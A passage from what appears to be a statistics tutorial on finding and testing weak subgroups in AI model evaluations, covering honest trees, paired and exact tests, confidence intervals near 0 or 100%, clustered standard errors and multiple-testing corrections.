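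The same happens with test questions. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 70% on one topic and 80% on each of the other 39. With 100 questions per topic, the weak topic has the lowest score about 61% of the time. With 50 questions per topic, it has the lowest score only 38% of the time, and otherwise the evaluator measures the wrong topic on the held-out half.

Hou and Fernández-Loría also compared honest and adaptive causal forests, which average many trees, on 7,500 benchmark datasets. The honest forests needed up to 27% more data to match the accuracy of the adaptive ones. Honest forests did reasonably well where effects varied little or the variation was hard to detect, and worst where the variation was large and easy to detect. Hou and Fernández-Loría conclude that honesty limits how closely a model fits its data, and should be used when it improves accuracy, not by default.

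That advice suits a company that wants the best prediction for each customer. It applies less to an evaluator who plans to publish that a model is 10 points worse on contract law, because the evaluator needs that number and its interval to be right for that particular slice. A smaller average error over all slices doesn't guarantee this.

### Trees for model performance

Zhang and colleagues use trees to find where a prediction model does badly. If the performance measure gives each item its own score, such as a squared error or a right-or-wrong mark, the evaluator replaces the outcome with the model's loss on that item and runs standard CART software to find groups with similar losses.

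Some measures have no value for a single item. The AUC, a common measure for medical risk scores, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen person with the disease a higher risk than a randomly chosen person without it. It takes two people to compute. For such measures Zhang and colleagues choose the split that maximizes the squared standardized difference,

(performance on the left − performance on the right)² / estimated variance of that difference.

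This is the square of a test statistic, so a large gap between two tiny groups earns no more than its precision warrants. The method needs only an estimate of performance in each group and of its variance. For the AUC in a group with n₁ people who have the disease and n₀ who don't, the variance is

[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)ξ₀ + (n₀ − 1)ξ₁] / (n₀n₁).

Here A is the AUC, ξ₀ is the covariance between two comparisons that share the same healthy person, and ξ₁ is the covariance between two that share the same sick person. When healthy people vastly outnumber sick ones, the variance is close to ξ₁/n₁, so a slice with only 20 cases of disease has a very uncertain AUC even if it includes thousands of healthy people.

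The researchers then prune the tree with a fixed penalty per split. The default penalty is 4, which corresponds to a difference of two standard errors. They tried the method on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 cases each, using squared error as the measure. When performance was the same everywhere, the tree made a false split in 2.2% of datasets. When there were four groups with different performance, it split on the right features and produced the right number of groups in only 3.2% of datasets, usually because it stopped too early. Two less strict versions got the four groups right in 4% and 7% of datasets, but made more false splits.

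Zhang and colleagues advise using one part of the data to find the groups and another to measure them. They followed this advice when evaluating a model that predicts six-year lung cancer risk on 48,909 participants in a lung cancer screening trial. Because cross-validation divides the data at random, they repeated the tree selection with 1,000 random seeds. In 70% of the runs the tree made no split, and the AUC for the whole group on the test data was 0.68. The other 30% produced subgroups from the same dataset, so an evaluator who had used a single seed might have reported one of them.

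The results were different for COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Its specificity, the share classed as low risk among people who were not arrested again, was around 0.9 for people over 37 with at most three prior offenses. It was below 0.3 for those with 15 or more prior offenses and for people aged 37 or under with 7 to 14.

*TIDE* (2026) grows a similar tree for language models, splitting a benchmark into groups of items according to how several models behave on them. Its criterion favors groups in which each model performs consistently and the models differ from one another. Both properties will look stronger in the items used for the search than in new ones, for the same reason a leaf's average does, so this method also needs a held-out half.

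### Comparing two models

Comparing two models on a slice resembles estimating a treatment effect, with model B as the treatment and model A as the control. But in a drug trial, each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so nobody observes the effect on one person. Much of the method in Athey and Imbens's paper deals with this problem. They can't calculate the squared error of an estimated effect directly, so they build a substitute from group averages.

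An evaluator can run both models on every question. The difference between their scores is then observed for each question: 1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right and 0 otherwise. The evaluator can treat this difference as the score, grow an ordinary tree on it and use the simpler version of the honest criterion.

Giving both models every question also makes the estimates more precise. In the contract law example, the two models disagreed on 18 of the 100 questions and B scored 6 points higher. The variance of the question-by-question difference is 0.18 − 0.06² = 0.176, so the standard error over 100 questions is 4.2 points. If the evaluator had instead given 50 of the questions to each model, like the two arms of a clinical trial, accuracies of 70% and 76% would have given a standard error of 8.9 points. That design would need more than four times as many questions to match the precision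 of the paired comparison.

### Searching by significance

Because the held-out half guarantees the validity of the final estimate, the evaluator can choose the search criterion purely for its ability to find real differences. Hadjipantelis, Chiang and Nagesh (2026), in *Significance-First Splitting*, propose searching with a test statistic. Their algorithm splits the data in two and grows a tree on the discovery half by picking the split with the largest squared t-statistic,

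t² = (U_R − U_L)² / (s² × C),

where U_L and U_R are the estimated treatment effects on the left and right, s² is the pooled variance of the outcomes, and C is the sum of 1/n over the four groups (treated and untreated on each side). It then prunes the tree by cross-validation with Athey and Imbens's honest criterion, still on the discovery half, and estimates the effect in each leaf on the other half.

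The argument for t² is that it responds only to differences in the effect. The honest criterion also favors splits on features that predict the outcome without changing the effect, and those splits don't help someone looking for subgroups. For comparisons of model performance, the standardized difference of Zhang and colleagues already serves the same purpose as t².

Hadjipantelis and colleagues warn against using the t-statistic of the best split as a test, since it is the largest of many. They therefore rely on pruning and advise against stopping the tree when p rises above 5%, although their software offers that option. A poor stopping rule would only waste held-out data on leaves that don't differ, and the estimates on the held-out half would still be unbiased.

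In simulations of three designs modified from Athey and Imbens's, with 200 datasets per design, the 90% intervals contained the true leaf average 90.3%, 89.4% and 90.0% of the time. These results confirm that the procedure is valid, as the proof implies, but don't show that searching by significance finds more.

The evidence on that question is mixed. Athey and Imbens had already tested a very similar combination in 2015, an honest tree that split on the squared t-statistic and used their own criterion for pruning. With 500 people in each half, its squared error was 1%, 6% and 24% higher than that of their preferred tree in the three designs. With 1,000, it was 2% higher, 1% lower and 38% higher. However, Hadjipantelis and colleagues report that a forest of their trees ranked customers by their response to marketing slightly better than a standard causal forest on three real datasets. Both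 forests average over many trees, so neither yields a single list of slices to report.

### Limits of honest estimation

An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2025), in *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects*, studied trees that split greedily, taking the best available split at each step, in the simplest case, where the treatment has the same effect on everyone. Any difference in estimated effects between groups is then noise, and noise is most extreme in small groups. The algorithm therefore splits off a group with very few observations, with a probability that doesn't vanish as the data grow.

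They prove that the largest error anywhere in such a tree can shrink more slowly than any power of the sample size. Honest estimation barely improves this, because it removes the bias from a tiny leaf's estimate but the leaf still has few items. The average error over the whole population can still be small, so a good overall fit doesn't show that every leaf is reliable. The evaluator also can't rely on the normal approximation behind the t-test in a leaf with a handful of items.

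The theorem covers trees whose leaves can have as few as one observation, but an evaluator can set a larger minimum. The software of Hadjipantelis and colleagues gives no estimate for a leaf with fewer than 5 held-out observations. That minimum is very low, since five right-or-wrong answers at 80% accuracy have a standard error of 18 percentage points.

Athey and Imbens write that researchers can report their intervals without concern about multiple testing. This is true of the search, since slices rejected in the discovery half don't count as tests. But an evaluator who takes six slices to the held-out half still runs six tests there, and the chance of a false discovery grows with the number of tests.

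Honest inference also treats the chosen subgroups as fixed. Berk, Olson and colleagues (2018), in *Using Recursive Partitioning to Find and Estimate Heterogenous Treatment Effects*, object that this leaves out much of the uncertainty. A new experiment would have different people and a different random split, so the search might well find different subgroups. Even with the same data, a second random split can lead to a different subgroup and a different p-value, which some statisticians call a p-value lottery. Berk and colleagues contrast honest inference, which is about the subgroups found, with "righteous" inference, which allows for the possibility that the search could have found others.

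Their righteous test uses all the data. The analyst lists every split the search could have chosen and shuffles the treatment labels at random, which removes any real effect of the treatment. After each shuffle, the analyst records the largest t-statistic among the splits. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which this maximum is at least as large as the t-statistic the search found.

Berk and colleagues applied it to a trial in Philadelphia that randomly assigned 1,559 low-risk people on probation to ordinary supervision or to almost none. Overall, light supervision hardly changed the number of people arrested again. The search found a subgroup of 116 people with more than six earlier probation sentences, who were 16.5 percentage points more likely to be arrested again under light supervision. An ordinary one-sided test on the same data gave a p-value of 0.03, but allowing for the search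 raised it to 0.17.

They add that an honest test would very likely have confirmed the finding with new data on about 1,500 people, enough to include a little over 100 with such records. This is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the difference in the new data would be about as large as 16.5 points. That figure comes from the same data in which the search picked the subgroup because its difference was large.

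The kind of inference an evaluator needs depends on the claim. A law firm that wants to know how well the model handles contract law needs an honest estimate for contract law, even though another split might have selected chemistry. The claim that the evaluation has identified the model's weakest topic is about the search, so a held-out test of one topic can't support it. The righteous test doesn't fully support it either, because a small p-value from that test is evidence that some subgroup differs but doesn't measure how often the search would find the same one again.

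Berk and colleagues suggest a more direct check: repeat the search on random resamples of the discovery data and see whether the same subgroups come up. An evaluator can do this before opening the held-out half. A real weakness can fail this check, because even a topic 10 points below all the others would come out lowest in fewer than four in ten fresh discovery halves of 50 questions per topic.

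## Choosing the test for a slice's gap

Once the evaluator has fixed a slice, standard tests apply to its held-out items. The evaluator must choose one test in advance, because running several and reporting the smallest p-value is another form of search. The choice depends on what the slice is compared with, how large a gap matters, and whether the scores violate the t-test's assumptions.

### A slice against the other items

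The usual test for this comparison is Welch's t-test,

t = (m_S − m_R) / √(s_S²/n_S + s_R²/n_R),

where m is the mean score, s² the sample variance and n the number of items. S stands for the slice and R for the remaining items. For the held-out contract law questions (37 of 50 right, against 80.3% of the other 1,950), the formula gives

t = (0.740 − 0.803) / √(0.196/50 + 0.158/1,950) = −0.063/0.063 = −1.0.

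The evaluator compares this value with a t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal curve because the variances are themselves estimates. How heavy they are depends on the degrees of freedom,

df = (a + b)² / [a²/(n_S − 1) + b²/(n_R − 1)], with a = s_S²/n_S and b = s_R²/n_R.

Here df is 51, and the one-sided p-value is 0.16. If the reference is a fixed target, such as the law firm's 75%, the term for the remaining items drops out.

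Student's original t-test assumes that both groups have the same variance and estimates it from their pooled data. With 50 items in the slice and 1,950 outside it, the outside items almost entirely determine that estimate. Suppose the scores are losses, and the slice has the same true mean loss as the rest but four times the variance. Student's test would then use a standard error about half as large as it should be, and a one-sided test at the 5% level would flag such slices about 19% of the time. Chung and colleagues use Welch's test because slices tend to differ from the rest in both variance and size.

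For right-or-wrong scores, equal accuracy implies equal variance, so pooling does less harm to a test of whether the gap is zero. When there is a gap, pooling still gives the wrong interval. If the model got half of the contract law questions right, the pooled standard error would be 5.7 points, while the correct one would be 7.2.

### Two models on the same items

To compare two models on a slice, the evaluator tests the mean of the question-by-question differences:

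t = d̄ / (s_d/√n), with n − 1 degrees of freedom,

where d̄ is the mean of the differences and s_d their standard deviation. This is the paired t-test. Suppose model B answers 41 of the 50 held-out contract law questions correctly. It gets 6 right that model A missed and misses 2 that A got right. B is 8 points ahead with a standard error of 5.6 points, so t is 1.4.

Without the pairing, the standard error would be 8.3 points instead of 5.6, and t about 1.0. Miller gives the relation between the two:

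SE_paired² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B,

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores, 0.55 in this example. If the two standard errors are equal, pairing cuts the variance by the fraction r. (Miller's own worked example puts the reduction at a third when r is 0.5, but the formula gives a half.) The gain comes from the models finding the same questions hard.

Right-or-wrong scores also allow an exact test, McNemar's, which uses only the questions on which the models disagree. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favor one as the other. The chance that B wins 6 or more of 8 disagreements is then 37/256, or 14%, and doubling it for a two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.29. A variant called the mid-p test counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives 0.18. The paired t-test gives 0.16.

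In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) compared these tests while building evalstats, a software package that picks a statistical method to suit an evaluation's size and type. The simulations drew samples of up to 100 items from real benchmark results. Arawjo randomly swapped the two models' scores on each item to create cases with no true difference.

| Test at the 5% level, right-or-wrong scores | False discoveries | Power |
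|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 4.2% | 36% |
| McNemar, mid-p | 3.2% | 34% |
| McNemar, exact | 1.7% | 29% |

On these figures, the paired t-test is at least as good as the mid-p test, which Arawjo recommends in line with earlier statistical advice. For continuous scores, Arawjo recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences. The paired t-test also had slightly more power for these scores (73% against 70%), with nearly the same rate of false discoveries. It also tests the mean difference, which is how this kind of gap is defined.

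### One-sided tests and tolerances

The evaluator tests a slice on the held-out half because it looked weak in the discovery half, so a one-sided test for weakness is appropriate. At the 5% level it requires a gap about 1.65 standard errors below zero, where a two-sided test requires 1.96 in either direction. However, it can't detect that a slice is unexpectedly strong. In a comparison of two models, either could be better, so a two-sided test is the safer default. The evaluator has to choose the direction of a one-sided test before seeing the held-out gap, because choosing it to match the gap's sign doubles the risk of a false positive from 5% to 10%.

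The null hypothesis can also allow for a gap that nobody minds. Suppose the law firm would accept a model that is up to 5 points worse on contract law than elsewhere. The null hypothesis is then that the gap is no worse than −5 points, and the test statistic becomes

t = (gap + 5) / standard error.

When the evaluator named contract law in advance and tested it on 100 questions, the gap was −10.3 points. The p-value was 0.015 against zero and 0.13 against the 5-point tolerance (t = −1.15). This is good evidence that the model is worse on contract law, but not that it is more than 5 points worse. The one-sided 95% confidence bound puts the model at least 2.7 points worse, so the test rejects any tolerance below 2.7 points and none above it.

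A null hypothesis of this kind covers a range of gaps. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) proves for its version of the test that, in large samples, the false discovery rate reaches 5% only if the true gap equals the tolerance. For any smaller gap, the rate falls towards zero.

They apply the test to 2,174 African-American and Caucasian defendants whom COMPAS, the reoffending score, had classed as high risk. The reoffending rate was higher among the African-American defendants, by at least 2.5 percentage points at 90% confidence. An auditor would therefore report a violation with a tolerance of 1 point but not with a tolerance of 3. The 2.5-point bound is probably too high, because the calculation treats the Caucasian rate as known although it is estimated from the same data.

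Showing that a gap exceeds a tolerance takes more questions than detecting a gap. If the true accuracy were 70% on contract law and 80% elsewhere, detecting a gap with 80% power would take about 130 contract law questions, but showing that it exceeds 5 points would take about 520. To establish that the model is at most 5 points worse on contract law, the evaluator must reverse the hypotheses and show that the lower end of the one-sided interval lies above −5.

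### Significant gaps that are too small to matter

With enough data, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. If a slice had 10,000 questions and the model scored 79% on it and 80% elsewhere, t would be about −2.5 and the p-value 0.007, though few customers would notice the difference. A test of whether the gap exceeds a set tolerance addresses this directly. Another option is to report an effect size alongside the p-value.

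Slice Finder, the tool that Chung and colleagues built to search for weak slices, requires a slice to pass a significance test and also to have a large enough effect size,

φ = √2 × (m_S − m_R) / √(s_S² + s_R²),

where the scores are losses. The denominator and the √2 together divide the gap by a typical standard deviation of a single item's loss, so φ = 1 means that the slice and the rest differ by one standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium, 0.8 large and 1.3 very large.

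In the census example, the effect size is 0.33 for people with doctorates, 0.28 for men and 0.18 for people in professional occupations. Professionals have a higher loss than men (0.45 against 0.41) but a smaller effect size, because their reference group also has a higher loss. People outside the professional occupations average about 0.33, while women, the reference group for men, average 0.22.

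Effect sizes can make serious gaps in right-or-wrong scores look minor. A single score at 80% accuracy has a standard deviation of 40 points, so the drop from 80% to 70% on contract law counts as a small effect of 0.24. Accuracy would have to fall to about 58% for the effect to count as medium. A tolerance in percentage points is more useful to a law firm that pays for each wrong answer. Effect sizes work better for measures such as log loss, whose units mean little to most readers.

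Requiring a minimum effect size, such as a measured gap of at least 5 points, along with a small p-value against zero also does not establish that the true gap is at least 5 points. In the 100-question evaluation, the measured gap was over 10 points and significantly different from zero, yet the true gap could easily have been 3.

### Scores near 0 or 100%

The t-test assumes that the mean score is roughly normally distributed. With 50 right-or-wrong scores, this assumption works well when accuracy is well away from 0% and 100%. For example, testing contract law's 37 out of 50 against an accuracy of exactly 80% gives a p-value of 0.19 with the exact binomial test and 0.17 with a t-test.

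The tests give different results when pass rates are near 100%. Suppose the evaluator also checks whether each answer cites only sources that exist. The model passes on 46 of the 50 contract law questions (92%) and 1,911 of the other 1,950 (98%), a gap of −6 points. Welch's test estimates the slice's standard error from the slice's own scores, which gives 3.9 points and a t of −1.5.

Fisher's exact test doesn't use standard errors. There were 43 failures among the 2,000 answers. If failures had nothing to do with topic, every way of distributing them over the questions would be equally likely. The p-value is the share of those arrangements that put 4 or more failures in contract law. The chances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 failures there are 33.3%, 37.5%, 20.2% and 6.9%, which leaves 2.1% for 4 or more.

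| One-sided test | p-value for 4 failures in 50 | False discoveries at the 5% level if the true rate is 98% | Power if the true rate is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welch's t-test | 0.065 | 0.3% | 57% |
| Student's t-test (equal variances) | 0.002 | 7.8% | 89% |
| Fisher's exact test | 0.021 | 1.8% | 75% |

Welch's test misses real weaknesses here because an unlucky slice has both a lower mean and a larger measured variance, and the larger variance shrinks t. Student's test instead reports weaknesses that aren't real, because it takes its variance almost entirely from the other questions and doesn't account for how skewed the distribution is when failures are few and rare. Fisher's test keeps its false discoveries below 5% and would have found this weakness.

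The failure is easier to see in intervals. If the model passed all 50 questions, the measured variance would be zero and the standard interval would run from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues show zero-width intervals like this, and others that extend past 100%, on a real tool-use test of 20 questions. If the true pass rate is 98%, a model will get a perfect score on 50 questions 36% of the time, so the standard interval misses the true rate at least that often.

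The Wilson interval corrects this by calculating a separate standard error for each candidate value of the true rate. It keeps a candidate if the measured score lies within 1.96 standard errors of it. The Clopper–Pearson interval keeps every candidate that an exact binomial test would not reject. For 50 passes out of 50, both intervals run from 92.9% to 100%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a real example of a rate near 0%. Anthropic tested its Claude 2 model on 328 prompts and judged that 4 of them drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The exact 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. The standard formula gives 0.03% to 2.41%, which makes the model look safer because both ends are lower.

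In simulations with right-or-wrong scores, Arawjo measured how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy. The bootstrap in the table repeatedly resamples the items at random and builds its interval from the spread of the resulting means.

| Interval | 15 items | 50 items | 100 items | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-interval | 72% | 88% | 91% | 17% |
| Bootstrap | 69% | 88% | 91% | 17% |
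| Wilson | 96% | 95% | 95% | 91% |

More than half of the simulated accuracies were at most 10% or at least 90%, which makes the t-interval look worse than it would on typical slices. In samples of 50 items from real benchmarks, the t-interval contained the true value 94% of the time. The Wilson interval is hardly wider, however, so there is little reason to prefer the t-interval. Miller considers the normal approximation adequate for tests with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree when there are thousands, but they point out that the relevant size is that of the subtask. A test with 4,000 questions therefore does not justify the approximation for a slice with 50.

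The two simulation studies reach different conclusions about intervals for the difference between paired models. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method, but Arawjo found that a simple formula by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage, 92% against 89%. The formula adds one imaginary disagreement in each model's favor before calculating the usual interval. For the 6 and 2 disagreements above, it gives an interval of −4 to +19 points.

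### Questions that share a source

All of these tests, including the exact ones, assume independent items. Suppose that the 50 held-out contract law questions concern ten contracts, with five questions each, and that the model gets 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 1 and 0 of them right. The total is still 37, but the model clearly failed to understand two of the contracts. The evaluator should then use a clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations from the mean within each contract before squaring them:

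SE = (1/n) × √[ G/(G − 1) × Σ (sum of (score − mean) within each cluster)² ],

where G is the number of clusters, here 10. The result is 11.6 points instead of 6.3, so the 50 questions are worth about 15 unrelated ones. The t-distribution now has G − 1 = 9 degrees of freedom, and a 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors each way instead of about 2.

Miller found that clustering increased the standard error by 10% on RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage, and by 88% on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages. The correction can change a conclusion. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a language model that was trained in rounds on problems it had proposed itself and tested on 889 items built from 25 templates. With standard errors clustered by template, the gain from the third round was significant in only one of four training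 runs by a two-sided test, and in two by a one-sided test.

Clustered standard errors become unreliable when there are few clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by filling templates with new names and numbers. The draws varied in how many templates they included.

| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary 95% intervals containing the truth | Intervals from resampling whole templates |
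|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row because its formula doesn't account for templates. Resampling whole templates helped, but ten templates are too few to show how much templates vary.

Qiu's remedy is to take that information from other data. If ρ is the correlation between scores on two items from the same source, and each source supplies m items, the variance grows by a factor known as the design effect,

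1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For these templates ρ was 0.74, so having ten problems per template multiplies the variance by 7.7 and the standard error by 2.8. Widening the ordinary intervals by the standard-error factor, with ρ estimated from other questions, brought coverage back to 93–98%. An evaluator who has split the data can estimate ρ from the discovery half or from the other topics, though ρ may differ in the chosen slice.

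Clustering and extreme scores can occur together. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) simulated small collections with about three texts per person. The standard interval was too narrow even after an adjustment for clustering. The best coverage came from the Agresti–Coull interval, which is similar to Wilson's, computed with the number of texts divided by the design effect.

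### Several answers to one question

Language models often give different answers to the same question, so evaluators may ask each question several times. The repeated answers form a cluster, and the simplest way to handle it is to average their scores and use the average as the question's single score.

In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. The variance of one score is then 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from the randomness of the answer. Asking each question K times divides only the 1/6 by K. With 50 questions, asking each one 10 times reduces the standard error from 7.1 to 4.5 points, and more repeats cannot bring it below 4.1.

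An evaluator who pooled the 500 answers as if they were independent would calculate a standard error of 2.2 points, half the correct figure. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) points out that the pooled interval is also wrong for benchmark accuracy, the average on these particular questions. The standard error for benchmark accuracy is 1.8 points, because only the randomness of the answers counts.

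The Claude 2 test also had this structure. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of the 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, but counted harmful cases by prompt, so the 4 cases give a rate per prompt. Dividing 4 by 1,640 would not give the rate per response, which is what users experience, because a flagged prompt can produce several harmful responses.

### Scores assigned by another model

A standard error measures only the uncertainty that comes from sampling the items. If a language model grades the answers and gives legal prose lower scores than equally good chemistry answers, contract law will look weak, and adding questions will shrink the p-value without correcting the bias. High agreement between the model's grades and human grades doesn't rule out this problem. Arawjo found that, on five-point scales, the risk of false discoveries peaked where agreement measures were between 0.8 and 0.9,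 a range usually called "almost perfect".

The remedy is to have people grade a random sample of the items, measure the average difference between their scores and the judge's, and correct the judge's mean by that amount. This method is called prediction-powered inference, and evalstats includes versions of the common tests that use it. If the squared correlation between judge and human scores is 0.4, then 30 human grades combined with 300 judge scores give an estimate about as precise as 47 human grades alone would.

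### Skewed losses and empirical likelihood

Losses are often skewed, with most of them small and a few very large. An alternative to the t-test in this case is empirical likelihood, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The method gives each observed score a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Among the sets of weights that make the weighted mean equal the gap being tested, it picks the one with the largest product. Without that constraint on the mean, the best weights are all equal. The further the constraint moves them from equality, the less compatible the data are with that gap. Minus twice the logarithm of the ratio of the constrained product to the unconstrained one follows a known distribution in large samples, so the evaluator doesn't have to estimate a variance. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that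 this approach handles skewed data better than the t-test.

In later work on tolerances, Tang and colleagues simulated audits of 1,000 observations in 26 separate groups of about 38. Each audit tested whether any group's disparity exceeded a tolerance of 0.25, with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests. They compared the one-sided t-test with three forms of empirical likelihood. The constrained form is meant for formal findings, and the split and adjusted split forms for early warnings. The false-flag columns give the share of audits that flagged at least one group when every group was exactly at the tolerance. The power columns give the share of groups flagged when all of them exceeded it, by 0.25 with normal data and by 0.10 with skewed (exponential) data.

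| Test | False flags, normal | False flags, skewed | Power, normal | Power, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided t-test | 3% | 0% | 25% | 28% |
| Constrained | 5% | 5% | 29% | 60% |
| Split | 27% | 37% | 32% | 56% |
| Adjusted split | 90% | 85% | 59% | 69% |

With normal data there is little reason to prefer either the t-test or the constrained form, especially since the false-flag rates come from only 100 simulated audits. With skewed data, the constrained form found twice as many violations as the t-test while keeping false flags at the intended level. The t-test loses power because a sample with a high mean loss also has a high variance, as in the citation example. The constrained form's advantage shrinks as violations grow. When every group exceeded the tolerance by 0.25, both tests found at least 98% of the violations. The simulation did not include right-or-wrong scores, for which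 exact tests are already available.

The early-warning forms are hard to recommend because part of their test statistic compares two random halves of the same group, which provides no information about the gap. In large samples, with the simulation's settings, the adjusted form is equivalent to a one-sided test at the 8% level that also flags a random 5% of the remaining groups. An evaluator who wants more sensitivity can instead run an ordinary one-sided test at about the 13% level. Compared with the adjusted form, this test has the same false-alarm rate when the true gap equals the tolerance, a lower rate when the gap is smaller, and more power when it is larger.

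## Correcting for the number of slices tested

A clean split makes each held-out test valid on its own. But if an evaluator tests 20 slices on the held-out half at the 5% level, and the model has no real weakness on any of them, the tests will produce one false alarm on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Athey and Imbens remark that researchers can report their intervals without concern about multiple testing. This holds for each leaf separately, but not for all the leaves in a tree together. In their simulations, the honest causal trees had between 4 and 12 leaves on average, and about 90% of the 90% intervals contained the true effect. Leaves have no people in common, so misses in different leaves are nearly independent. The chance that every interval in a tree contains the true effect is therefore about 0.9⁴ = 66% with four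 leaves and 0.9¹² = 28% with twelve.

Reporting only the significant held-out results also brings back selection bias. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 75% on one topic and 80% elsewhere. With 50 held-out questions on the topic, the difference is significant at the 5% level about one time in six, and in those cases the topic's score averages 65.5%. An evaluator who tests ten slices on the held-out half should therefore publish all ten estimates and mark the significant ones.

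### Four correction procedures

Suppose an evaluator takes ten topics to the held-out half and gets these one-sided p-values:

0.001, 0.0052, 0.012, 0.019, 0.024, 0.041, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60, 0.80.

Without a correction, six of the ten topics count as weak at the 5% level. Four standard procedures set stricter cutoffs. Below, m is the number of tests and α is the error rate the evaluator will accept.

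The Bonferroni procedure flags every slice whose p-value is at or below α/m. Here the cutoff is 0.05/10 = 0.005, which only the first topic meets. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the family-wise error rate is at most m × α/m = α, whether or not the tests are independent.

Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, relaxes the cutoff after each discovery:

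1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its cutoff, and flag the slices before it.

The second topic's p-value of 0.0052 now passes because it is below the cutoff of 0.05/9 = 0.0056. The third topic's p-value of 0.012 exceeds 0.05/8 = 0.0063, so the procedure stops with two discoveries.

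Holm's procedure still controls the family-wise error rate. Suppose that m₀ of the slices have no real gap. The chance that any of their p-values is at or below α/m₀ is at most m₀ × α/m₀ = α. If all of their p-values are above α/m₀, the procedure flags none of these slices. At most m − m₀ slices, all with real gaps, come before the first of them in the sorted list, so its cutoff is at most α/m₀ and the procedure stops there or earlier. Like Bonferroni's, this argument doesn't depend on how the tests are related.

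The third procedure comes from Benjamini and Hochberg and controls the false discovery rate:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Starting from the largest, compare the p-value in position i with iα/m.
3. Stop at the first one that is at or below its cutoff, and flag that slice and all those with smaller p-values.

The sixth topic's 0.041 exceeds its cutoff of 0.030, but the fifth topic's 0.024 is below 0.025, so the procedure flags five topics.

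*The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) gives a version that works under any form of dependence. It follows the same steps but first divides α by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. For ten tests this sum is 2.93, so every cutoff shrinks by nearly two-thirds and only the first topic passes.

| Position | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff | Benjamini–Yekutieli cutoff |
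|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
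| 9 | 0.60 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |
| Topics flagged | 6 (uncorrected) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Holm recommends his procedure wherever people use Bonferroni's, because it never flags fewer slices and often flags more. In his example of ten independent tests, four have no effect, four have very large effects and two have moderate ones. Bonferroni detects both moderate effects 44% of the time and Holm's procedure 57% of the time. Holm makes an exception for confidence intervals, which his procedure doesn't make any narrower. For all ten intervals to be correct with 95% probability, the evaluator still needs a 99.5% interval for each slice, which extends 2.81 standard errors each way instead of 1.96.

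The reasoning behind the Benjamini–Hochberg cutoffs is easiest to see with a single cutoff for all ten p-values. A cutoff of 0.024 would produce at most 10 × 0.024 = 0.24 false alarms on average. It flags five topics, so an estimated 0.24/5 = 4.8% of them are false alarms. A cutoff of 0.041 flags six topics and raises the estimate to 0.41/6 = 6.8%, which is above α. Benjamini and Hochberg show that their procedure picks the cutoff that flags the most slices while keeping this estimate at or below α.

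The procedure works down from the largest p-value, so it can flag a slice whose p-value misses its own cutoff. If the fourth p-value were 0.022, it would exceed its cutoff of 0.020, but the fifth would still pass, so the procedure would flag all five topics. Holm's procedure starts from the smallest p-value and stops at the first one that misses its cutoff.

Both false discovery procedures can be improved. With independent tests, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below α times the share of slices with no real gap. If four of the ten topics are truly weak, the rate is at most 3% when α is 5%. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (2026) presents a procedure that flags everything the original does and sometimes more. Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2025), in *Bringing closure to FDR control*, do the same for the Benjamini–Yekutieli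 procedure.

### What counts as the family

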